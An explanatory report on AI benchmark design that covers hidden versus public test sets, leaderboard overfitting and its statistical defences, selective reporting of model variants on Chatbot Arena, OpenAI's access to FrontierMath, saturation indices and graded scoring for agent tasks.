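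If a developer has released its model for download, testers can reduce this risk by running the model on servers that belong to someone else. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through another company, Fireworks, for data security. Epoch AI says the connection failed so often that it tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

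Some benchmark maintainers publish the questions and hide only the answers. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, has long done this and marks the answers that entrants submit. This stops a model from memorising the official answers, but a developer can still pay experts or use a strong model to answer the questions, then train on the results. The method works best when the questions are so hard that working out the answers is expensive.

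Other benchmarks rely on new questions. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as competitions and papers. RealMath takes mathematics questions from papers that appeared after a model's training data ended. This approach works only for models whose training data predates the questions, so the maintainers have to keep adding new ones. Even then, the answer may already be in the training data if someone solved the same problem years ago under another name.

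### First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) uses each question only once and has experts grade the models' proofs. In February, the team published ten questions from its own research, with encrypted answers that it planned to unlock about a week later. The team's own proofs, each about five pages or less, had never appeared online or in a talk, so models could search the web freely and anyone could examine the questions.

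To choose the questions, the mathematicians tested about 20 on Google and OpenAI models, which carried some risk of a leak. They dropped any question for which a model found an existing answer they didn't know about. They switched off the option to share their data for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. They kept their own proofs out of these tests, so a leak would have exposed the questions but not the answers.

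*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the second batch, in June. The organisers admitted only publicly available models, because companies' internal systems had done far better than their public ones in February and outsiders couldn't see how. OpenAI and three academic groups took part. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten problems essentially right. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which used the same model but let it consult others when stuck, got six or seven.

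Ten questions can't measure ability precisely. The 95% Wilson interval for six right out of ten runs from 31% to 83%. Partly for this reason, Abouzaid and colleagues didn't call the first batch a benchmark. They estimate that a typical mathematician could produce only a few such questions a year.

### How large a gap has to be

A public set and a hidden set contain different questions, so a tester can't pair them and their chance errors add up. For a model that scores p on both, the standard error of the gap is

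SE(gap) = √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two sets. The table shows how large the gap must be to fall outside the 95% range of chance, and how large a true gap must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. It assumes scores near 50% and, for Humanity's Last Exam, a private set of 500 questions.

| Comparison | Items | Gap outside the range of chance | Gap detected 80% of the time |
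|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, public and private | 2,500 and 500 | 5 points | 7 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private and private | 120 and 120 | 13 points | 18 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, public and private | 10 and 285 | 32 points | 45 points |

The smaller set largely determines the result. With 500 private questions, even an unlimited number of public ones would reduce the first figure for Humanity's Last Exam only from 4.8 points to 4.4. FrontierMath's ten public problems illustrate the format well but are useless for detecting overfitting.

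The tester can check whether the public and private questions differ in difficulty by comparing several models on both sets. If every model scores 8 points lower on the private questions, those questions are probably harder. If one model scores 20 points lower and the others 8, that model probably has an advantage on the public questions. This check fails if all the models have trained on the public set.

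A split also detects little near the ceiling, where memorised answers can add only a few points.

### The gaps that keepers have published

Humanity's Last Exam has not published a comparison between its public and private sets, and Scale AI says on its page that it does not report results on the held-out questions. So nobody outside the project can tell how much of the rise in scores from single digits to more than 50% is due to overfitting. A comparison would also be harder to interpret now, because the organisers moved some of the harder private questions into HLE-Rolling, and the remaining ones may be easier than the original public set.

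Epoch AI has published comparisons between FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI has and those whose solutions it doesn't have. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, in the version before the June 2026 corrections, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and solutions to all 28.

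| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | −32 |

The first difference is in the direction overfitting would produce, but it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. A 10-point effect from overfitting could easily go undetected in sets of this size, so the result is weak evidence either way.

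In Tier 4, the models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was no evidence of overfitting. Leaked solutions can't explain the difference, which suggests that the held-out problems were easier for the models. An exact test, which doesn't need the bell curve approximation, gives a probability of about 3% for a difference as unlikely as GPT-5.2 Pro's, and about 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro's. Easier held-out problems could have hidden a modest amount of overfitting. Faulty problems could also have distorted the comparison, since Epoch AI later found errors in 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems.

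Results from a Google or Anthropic model on the same two groups of problems would help to separate these explanations. If that model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, those problems would almost certainly be easier.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

Entrants can overfit to a hidden answer key without seeing it if they can submit answers many times. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and an entrant submits 100 sheets of random answers. By luck, some will score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 sheets by majority vote. Each sheet now agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet will score about 60%, although the entrant knows nothing about the subject and would still get about 50% on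 new questions.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that resists such attacks. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. In the example, the leaderboard would show the same score for nearly every random sheet, so the entrant couldn't tell which sheets to reverse.

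Blum and Hardt prove how well this works. With k submissions and n questions, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √k, but the Ladder's error is at most about

(log k / n)^(1/3)

times a constant. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first error by 10 and the second by about 1.26. The proof uses the fact that an entrant can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, so the leaderboard can give only a limited number of different sequences of replies. The protection still needs a large test, because halving this worst-case error takes eight times as many questions. They also prove that no method can reduce the error below about (log k / n)^(1/2).

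The worst case may be rare. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition with the Ladder, the leaderboard didn't differ significantly from the original, because the entrants had hardly overfitted. But an attacker with many accounts can weaken the protection, because the Ladder stores scores separately for each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

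*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) analyses Thresholdout, a related method for a researcher who wants to check results from an open dataset repeatedly against a hidden one. For each check, Thresholdout compares the results on the two datasets. If they are close, it returns the open result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. The accuracy guarantee holds even when the researcher uses earlier replies to choose the next check, but the method can answer only a limited number of checks that exceed the threshold.

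Benchmark maintainers could borrow this idea by publishing the gap between public and hidden scores only when it exceeds a threshold. That would warn readers about overfitting while giving developers little feedback to train on. Neither method helps if the questions leak, since both control only what entrants learn from scores.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also gain from luck without learning anything about the questions. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes the best score. Each variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true ability. The chance that all ten do so is

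0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

so the best score is as likely as not to be at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average gain is 1.54 standard errors. That is about 1.5 points on 2,500 questions for models that score 50%, but 12 points on the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Secrecy doesn't prevent this kind of gain, but publishing every attempt does.

The gain is smaller when the variants answer the same questions, because their scores share some of the same random error. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the average gain falls to about 1.1 standard errors. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a model's lead is no longer good evidence that the developer has a better model. Testing 27 variants requires as large a lead as testing 5 to 19 independent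 ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

Outsiders can't observe that similarity, and it is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation between the versions' answers was 0.90 across all the questions pooled together, but only 0.46 for the overall scores. Because the overall score weighted the two tests equally and GSM8K had less than a tenth of the questions, GSM8K contributed 91% of the chance error. The versions also agreed less often on GSM8K. The choice of population matters too. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects as the random sample.

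Most leads on public leaderboards are so small that they could be due to chance, whether or not the developer tested hidden variants. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were within the range of chance even if the developer had tested only one variant.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in a single month before it released Llama 4. Users there type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues examined records of two million comparisons and found that developers could test several variants privately without ever publishing the scores of those they didn't release.

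The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could affect ratings. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A simulation suggested much bigger gains from testing many variants, but the paper gives conflicting figures of about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20.

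Frequent testing also gives developers more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

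LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argued that even this disappears as new votes come in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Finally, it argued that ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, can't show what would happen on the Arena.

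LMArena is probably right about how much luck can affect ratings. The ratings of the identical models had 95% margins of about 21 points, so their standard errors were about 11 points. A difference of 17 points is normal with errors that large, and the best of ten equally good variants would gain about 16 points by luck. A gain of 100 points would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, makes this distinction between luck and real differences, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

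That argument doesn't settle whether the practice is fair. A developer that tests 27 variants can choose the one Arena voters like best, which gives it an advantage over a rival that tests only one. Voters may really prefer the chosen variant even if it is no better at anything else. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply skipped this point, because choosing the best score and hiding the rest encourages developers to game the site. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena depends on the reputation of its leaderboard.

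Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned to mark a model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This rule would cover Meta's 27 variants, but not the ten that Singh and colleagues counted for Google. The new votes would address luck, because they are cast after the developer chooses a variant and so are not biased by that choice. On a benchmark with fixed questions, a lucky score stays on the leaderboard until someone reruns the test.

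### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had most of its solutions, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%, but still didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

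In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told about OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, but it could have told contributors without permission that an AI company was paying.

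Besiroglu had pointed to a held-out set, unseen by OpenAI, as a safeguard that let Epoch AI verify results independently. An Effective Altruism Forum user called bruce noted that this set didn't exist yet. Epoch AI confirmed in a clarification that it was still finalising the 50-problem set. OpenAI would receive the problems but not their solutions. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, it was holding out 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 and 20 complete problems in Tier 4.

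OpenAI and Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that started the dispute, argued that a written commitment would deter misuse better because breaking it would carry more legal risk.

A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't prevent a developer from using them in other ways. It could run several versions of a model on them and release the one that scores best, as in the example with ten variants. It could also notice that its models are weak in one branch of mathematics and collect more training data for that branch. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either, but no other company had the same opportunity.

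### Two scores for o3

In April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10% for the released version of o3, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced in December. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, so the two scores belong to different models. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may also have used a better harness, allowed the model more computation, or run it on a different set of problems, since OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290.

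The difference in problems can't easily account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means the model solved 29. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, it would have scored 16% there. If the 180 also included all ten problems that are now public, and the model solved those too, it would have scored 22%. The model version, the harness and the amount of computation probably explain much of the rest, but nobody has published a test that varies them one at a time.

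Training on the problems is also a poor explanation for the gap. It would have raised the released model's score in Epoch AI's test too, unless OpenAI had trained only the prerelease version on them. The episode is better evidence that scores should be reported with the model version, problem set and computation budget. The discrepancy was harder to resolve because the problems were hidden, so outsiders couldn't run o3 on them under both sets of conditions.

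### Private tests in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis has tripled the share of its Intelligence Index that depends on hidden material. It doubled the share to 40% on September 4, 2026, saying this makes the tests harder for developers to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, announced on October 27, raised it to 60% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 60% consists of AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience, CritPt and AutomationBench.

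"Private" covers different degrees of secrecy. In September, the company counted CritPt as private because its solutions were hidden, while version 5 uses a private selection of CritPt's questions. Most of the 60% is also semi-private at best, because testing many of the models means sending the questions to their developers' servers.

The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5, scoring 46 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. The wider gap could mean that Kimi had overfitted to public tests and did worse on the private ones, but the scores alone don't establish that. Artificial Analysis describes the change as a widening gap between open and closed models. Kimi's developer had planned to release the model for download but had not yet done so.

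The comparison can't support that conclusion, because version 5 changed much more than the secrecy of the tests. It added two tests, revised three, dropped three others and changed the weights. Adding a test of scientific research tasks lowers the score of a model that is weak at them, whether or not the test is secret.

Kimi's largest deficits are on two tests that aren't private. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 59%. The tests have weights of 10% and 15%, so these differences account for about 7 of the 12 points. Kimi also trailed by 16 points on the private CritPt questions, which contributes 1.6 points to the gap.

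Overfitting may still have contributed. Kimi had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that the model sometimes reproduced the test's hidden rules. To measure the effect of overfitting, a tester would have to compare a model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty, without changing its weights.

### The case for openness

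Outsiders can find wrong answers in a public benchmark, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam, and see whether its questions test what their makers intended. With a hidden test, readers depend on its keepers to look for shortcuts and report them. Epoch AI, for example, disclosed that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

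Openness also helps expose misconduct by a benchmark's operators. LMArena publishes its ranking software and some of its data so that anyone can audit the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues criticised LMArena using that data and records they collected themselves. An equally critical audit of a fully secret leaderboard would need its operators' cooperation.

A public test is also fairer in one respect, because every developer gets the same chance to study it. FrontierMath, by contrast, was hidden from most developers but not from the one that paid for it. A university group can run a public test without asking permission, and two laboratories that disagree about a score can repeat the test and find out why.

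### The case for secrecy

Benchmark maintainers can't make a question secret again once they have published it. If they are unsure whether developers will train on their questions, they can hide them at first and still publish them at any time. Hiding matters most for questions that take specialists days of work, since a single leak can spoil them for every later model.

Open checking can't replace hidden questions. An outsider can confirm that every answer in a public test is correct and still not know whether a model worked the answers out or remembered them, since leaks are hard to detect. A public score can be reproducible without showing much about how the model handles new problems. Hidden questions also let testers give models the web access they would have in normal use, with less risk that the models will find the answers online.

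The keepers of a secret test can still be accountable for it. They can publish every score, disclose who has had access to the questions and let independent experts inspect them. They can also release old questions once they have replaced them, so that outsiders can check past results. Replacing questions requires a steady supply of new ones, which is affordable for short factual questions but much less so for research mathematics.

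For many benchmarks, the best compromise is a public sample that closely matches the hidden questions. Artificial Analysis has released one for AA-Omniscience, chosen so that models' accuracy and hallucination rates are consistent across the two sets. Outsiders can look for faults in the sample, and if a future model does much better on it than on the hidden questions, a difference in difficulty is an unlikely explanation. With 3,000 hidden questions and scores near 50%, a public sample of about 440 would be enough to distinguish a 5-point gap from chance.

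## Studies of many benchmarks: when they stop separating the best models

The best models can all score near the top of a benchmark even when its questions are kept secret. Epoch AI hid nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, yet the best model now solves almost all of them. To find out which features keep a benchmark useful for longer, Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and authorship, along with the scores of the five models that did best on it.

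### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and the top score is near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but still well below the limit, they call the benchmark stagnated. The definition of saturation doesn't use human performance, since a benchmark can still separate models that all outperform people.

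The difference matters because stagnation can end. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, on which models had similar scores until a breakthrough in model design.

Such jumps are fairly common. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. It sorts 1,079 records of the best score over time by their shape. In 460 records the best score rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed almost flat before a sudden jump. A flat record can mean that models have reached the ceiling, that methods have stalled or that researchers have lost interest, and the shape doesn't show which. Loss of interest is plausible because only about half of the benchmarks had results from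 three or more dates.

### An index of how close the leaders are

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index, S:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

S = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and n is the number of items. R is the gap between the two scores divided by its standard error, which is calculated by dividing by √n instead of the usual n. They chose √n to keep the number of items from having too much influence. S is 1 if the two models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows. They call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly.

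Using √n instead of n has a large effect on the index. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 88%. With √n, the standard error of the gap is 7.5 points, R is 0.53 and the index is 0.75, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With the full n, the standard error is 1.3 points, R is about 3 and the index is 0.0001, so the two models are clearly different by the usual statistical standards.

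The same thing happens with the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as case studies. The table gives their index and what it would be if the formula ignored the number of items or used all of them:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index ignoring n | Index with √n | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
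| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

All five are very highly saturated if the formula ignores n, and only LiveBench is still highly saturated if it uses the full n. The order hardly changes. The sensitivity tests by Akhtar and colleagues show the same pattern across all 60 benchmarks. Rankings with √n correlated at 0.88 with those that ignored n and at 0.92 with those that used the full n. But of the five classes, from very low to very high, only 23% of benchmarks stayed in the same one when the formula ignored n, and only 18% when it used the full n. When the index used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% stayed in the same class. The index is therefore fairly reliable for comparing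 the saturation of two benchmarks, but the figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the settings.

Using the full n wouldn't be enough to fix the classes, because the cut-offs don't correspond to statistical significance. A gap is significant at the 5% level when R is above 1.96, which means an index below 0.02. With the full n, MATH-500 would get an index of 0.14 and count as having low saturation, although its leaders are only five questions apart, a gap that could easily be chance.

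The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of an estimated ceiling, so every benchmark is at its ceiling by definition. LiveBench, which they describe as stagnated, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%. Models can probably still improve on some of the 29 benchmarks.

### Age and size

Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks released in the past 24 months were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than 60 months old. The trend was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the features. They conclude that long exposure drives saturation because developers repeatedly tune their models to the same test.

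That regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but with at least nine features and only 60 benchmarks, it could fit the data closely without being able to predict the result for a new benchmark. An effect of age also has a simpler explanation. The makers of older benchmarks wrote questions for weaker models, so the questions would have become easy for today's models even if nobody had tuned anything to them.

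After accounting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between a benchmark's popularity, measured by citations, and its saturation, with a 12% probability of getting one at least that strong by chance. They treat this as no association, but they treat an equally uncertain age trend as pointing in the expected direction. With only 60 benchmarks, a significance test could miss a moderate effect of either popularity or age.

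Size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Part of this link comes from the formula, which gives a larger benchmark a lower index even if the models' scores are identical. For example, scores of 92% and 88% give an index of 0.91 on 100 items, 0.75 on 1,000 and 0.41 on 10,000. An index of separability should reflect the greater precision of larger tests, but the finding adds little to what the standard error formula already implies, and it isn't evidence that leading models stay further apart on large benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues could check whether they do by comparing size with the version of the index that ignores the number of items.

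### Who wrote the questions and who can see them

Experts wrote 24 of the benchmarks and crowdworkers wrote 18. Another 13 combined human and automatic work, and 5 were fully synthetic. The expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This agrees with measurement theory, since experts can write questions that are hard for strong models. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from a larger collection, as examples that had lasted.

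Expert authorship doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long, though. The study's records list both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond as expert-written, and MATH-500 was among the most saturated benchmarks. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, and its hardest tier didn't stay useful for long either.

The best-known finding, that private tests offer no protection against saturation, is based on very few benchmarks. The June 2026 copy of the paper counts eight private benchmarks, and the current version counts four. Since 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, there is about a 6% chance that none of four picked at random would be highly saturated. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been highly saturated, the difference in rates would not have been statistically significant. Comparing the index values is more sensitive, but with four private benchmarks it can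 detect only a very large difference.

FrontierMath is probably better evidence that keeping questions private doesn't keep a benchmark hard. But benchmark makers hide questions mainly to prevent inflated scores, and the index doesn't measure whether scores are inflated. Five models can tie on a private test because they are equally good. A leak can make a benchmark look less saturated if one model has memorised the answers and scores well above the rest.

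Several other features made no clear difference. Multiple-choice benchmarks were about as saturated as those with free-form answers, and benchmarks that generate questions from templates didn't differ significantly from the others. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also almost two years older on average, and researchers have had longer to find their faults.

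### The retirement of GPQA Diamond

On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index because of saturation. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the benchmark's top five models had scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.88 for 198 questions. (Their records mistakenly list 564 questions, which would lower the index only to 0.80.) The best scores later rose to about 95%, so GPQA Diamond could still measure progress between model generations for some time after it had stopped ranking the leaders reliably.

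The same update added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about 100 long documents, and graders check the answers against 1,275 criteria. A model gets credit for a document only if it meets all of that document's criteria, about 13 on average. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2%.

These scores are well below the maximum, but much of the gap comes from strict grading. If a model met each criterion independently 92% of the time, it would meet all 13 about 34% of the time. GPT-6 Astra may therefore already meet around nine criteria in ten, though the true share is probably lower because mistakes tend to cluster in the same documents. With only 100 documents, the 5-point lead could also be due to chance.

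Each retired benchmark makes it harder to compare models over time. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 of the documents that seven developers published with their leading models. Only a third of the results on agent tasks were comparable with those of the same developer's previous model, with the same benchmark, version, selection of tasks and harness.

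Models behind the frontier can end up with no benchmarks in common with the best models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for them on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models show their strongest results. It also warns that a missing score doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, because a developer may omit a score to save money or to look better.

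### What pass/fail grading leaves out

Dong and colleagues argue that many agent benchmarks stop separating models because of how the tasks are graded, and that the same tasks could still separate the models. They rescored published results from eight benchmarks and grouped the top ten agents on each into tiers of agents that a statistical test can't separate.

In September 2024, the top ten agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 percentage points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. These ten agents had nearly the same scores but failed different tasks. Each solved only 76% to 80% of the tasks, while together they solved 91%, so a ceiling doesn't explain the narrow range.

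Errors in the software tests add to the problem. When other researchers strengthened the tests, 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions failed. This share varied by about 2 points between agents, while agents next to each other in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the results reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that hadn't been tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The corrections did help separate the top 30 agents into broader tiers, reducing the leading tier from 23 agents to 5.

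Pass/fail grading also gives no credit for doing better than the pass mark. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it meets a time limit, so a query that barely passes gets the same score as one that is ten times faster.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of pass/fail grading on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contest problems in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. The official score has no fixed pass mark and separates the top ten models into three tiers. When they instead gave one point for reaching the median human contestant's level and none otherwise, all ten models fell into a single tier, and five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all attempts beat the median human, and these all received the same one point no matter how far above the median they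 scored.

### A graded score with room at the top

Their alternative measures each result against a baseline and a strong reference solution. For a quantity J where higher is better, such as speed, the score on a task is

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the solution passes the ordinary correctness checks and 0 if it fails, so a fast but wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose the original query takes 8 seconds and the reference solution takes 2, a fourfold speedup. An agent that cuts the time to 4 seconds has doubled the speed and scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. At 2 seconds it scores 1, and at 1 second it scores 1.5. To reach the maximum of 3, it needs a 64-fold speedup, which means running the query in an eighth of a second.

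The logarithm follows from requiring that the score not depend on the units of measurement and that successive improvements earn the sum of their separate credits. Doubling the speed twice then earns as much as quadrupling it once. Without the logarithm, a few tasks with huge values would dominate the total. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks would account for 79% of it. The cap of 3 prevents a similar problem with weak references. In a benchmark of code speedups, one reference solution was only 0.1% faster than the original, and that task would have made up a third of the uncapped score.

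The usual remedy for a benchmark that everyone passes is a higher pass mark. Dong and colleagues tried several on the same ALE-Bench results, using 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 later ones:

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the top ten, earlier models | Tiers in the top ten, later models | Earlier models that score zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the level of the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
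| Pass at the level of the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded score with a cap of 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Each pass mark separates models in only one range of ability, as item response theory would predict. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level helps separate the newest models but gives most of the older ones zero. Partial credit that stops at the human level doesn't help separate the newest models, because they are above that level. The graded score separates models in both groups. This is only one benchmark with 40 problems, and Dong and colleagues had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the later models, though the result held for the 32 models whose dates they could verify.

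The graded score has no advantage where pass/fail grading still separates the models. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, pass/fail grading by medals sorted the models into four tiers and the graded score sorted them into three. The graded score also requires tasks with a measurable quantity. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a limit, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified.

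They also ran four models on 13 of those 18 Terminal-Bench tasks, three times each. Three of the models tied on pass rate, but on an investment portfolio optimisation task, one of them, Claude Opus 5, reached a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Differences on single tasks were large, but the evidence for an overall ranking was borderline. Pass/fail grading separated three of the six pairs of models, and grading by the measured quantities separated four.

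A graded score is also appropriate only when further improvement matters. If a web page has to load within a second, its owner may not care whether the database query behind it takes a tenth or a hundredth of a second. In that case, pass/fail is the right measure. Dong and colleagues report cost separately so that readers can weigh it against quality. Six agents tied near the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed more than sevenfold in the number of tokens they used, which could matter more to a customer than a faster query.

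### Easy questions that models must always get right

A benchmark can also separate models by testing how consistently they answer easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 24, 2026) introduced 544 simple questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. In one public example, the model is shown several coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

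The top five of the 18 models tested on Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. When every answer in a family of questions had to be right, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader with 92.4%. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text questions.

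Much of that fall is arithmetic. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower scores therefore restate the same error rate in a form that matters to someone who wants to automate a task and can't accept occasional failures. They don't show that the models are less reliable than their single-answer scores imply.

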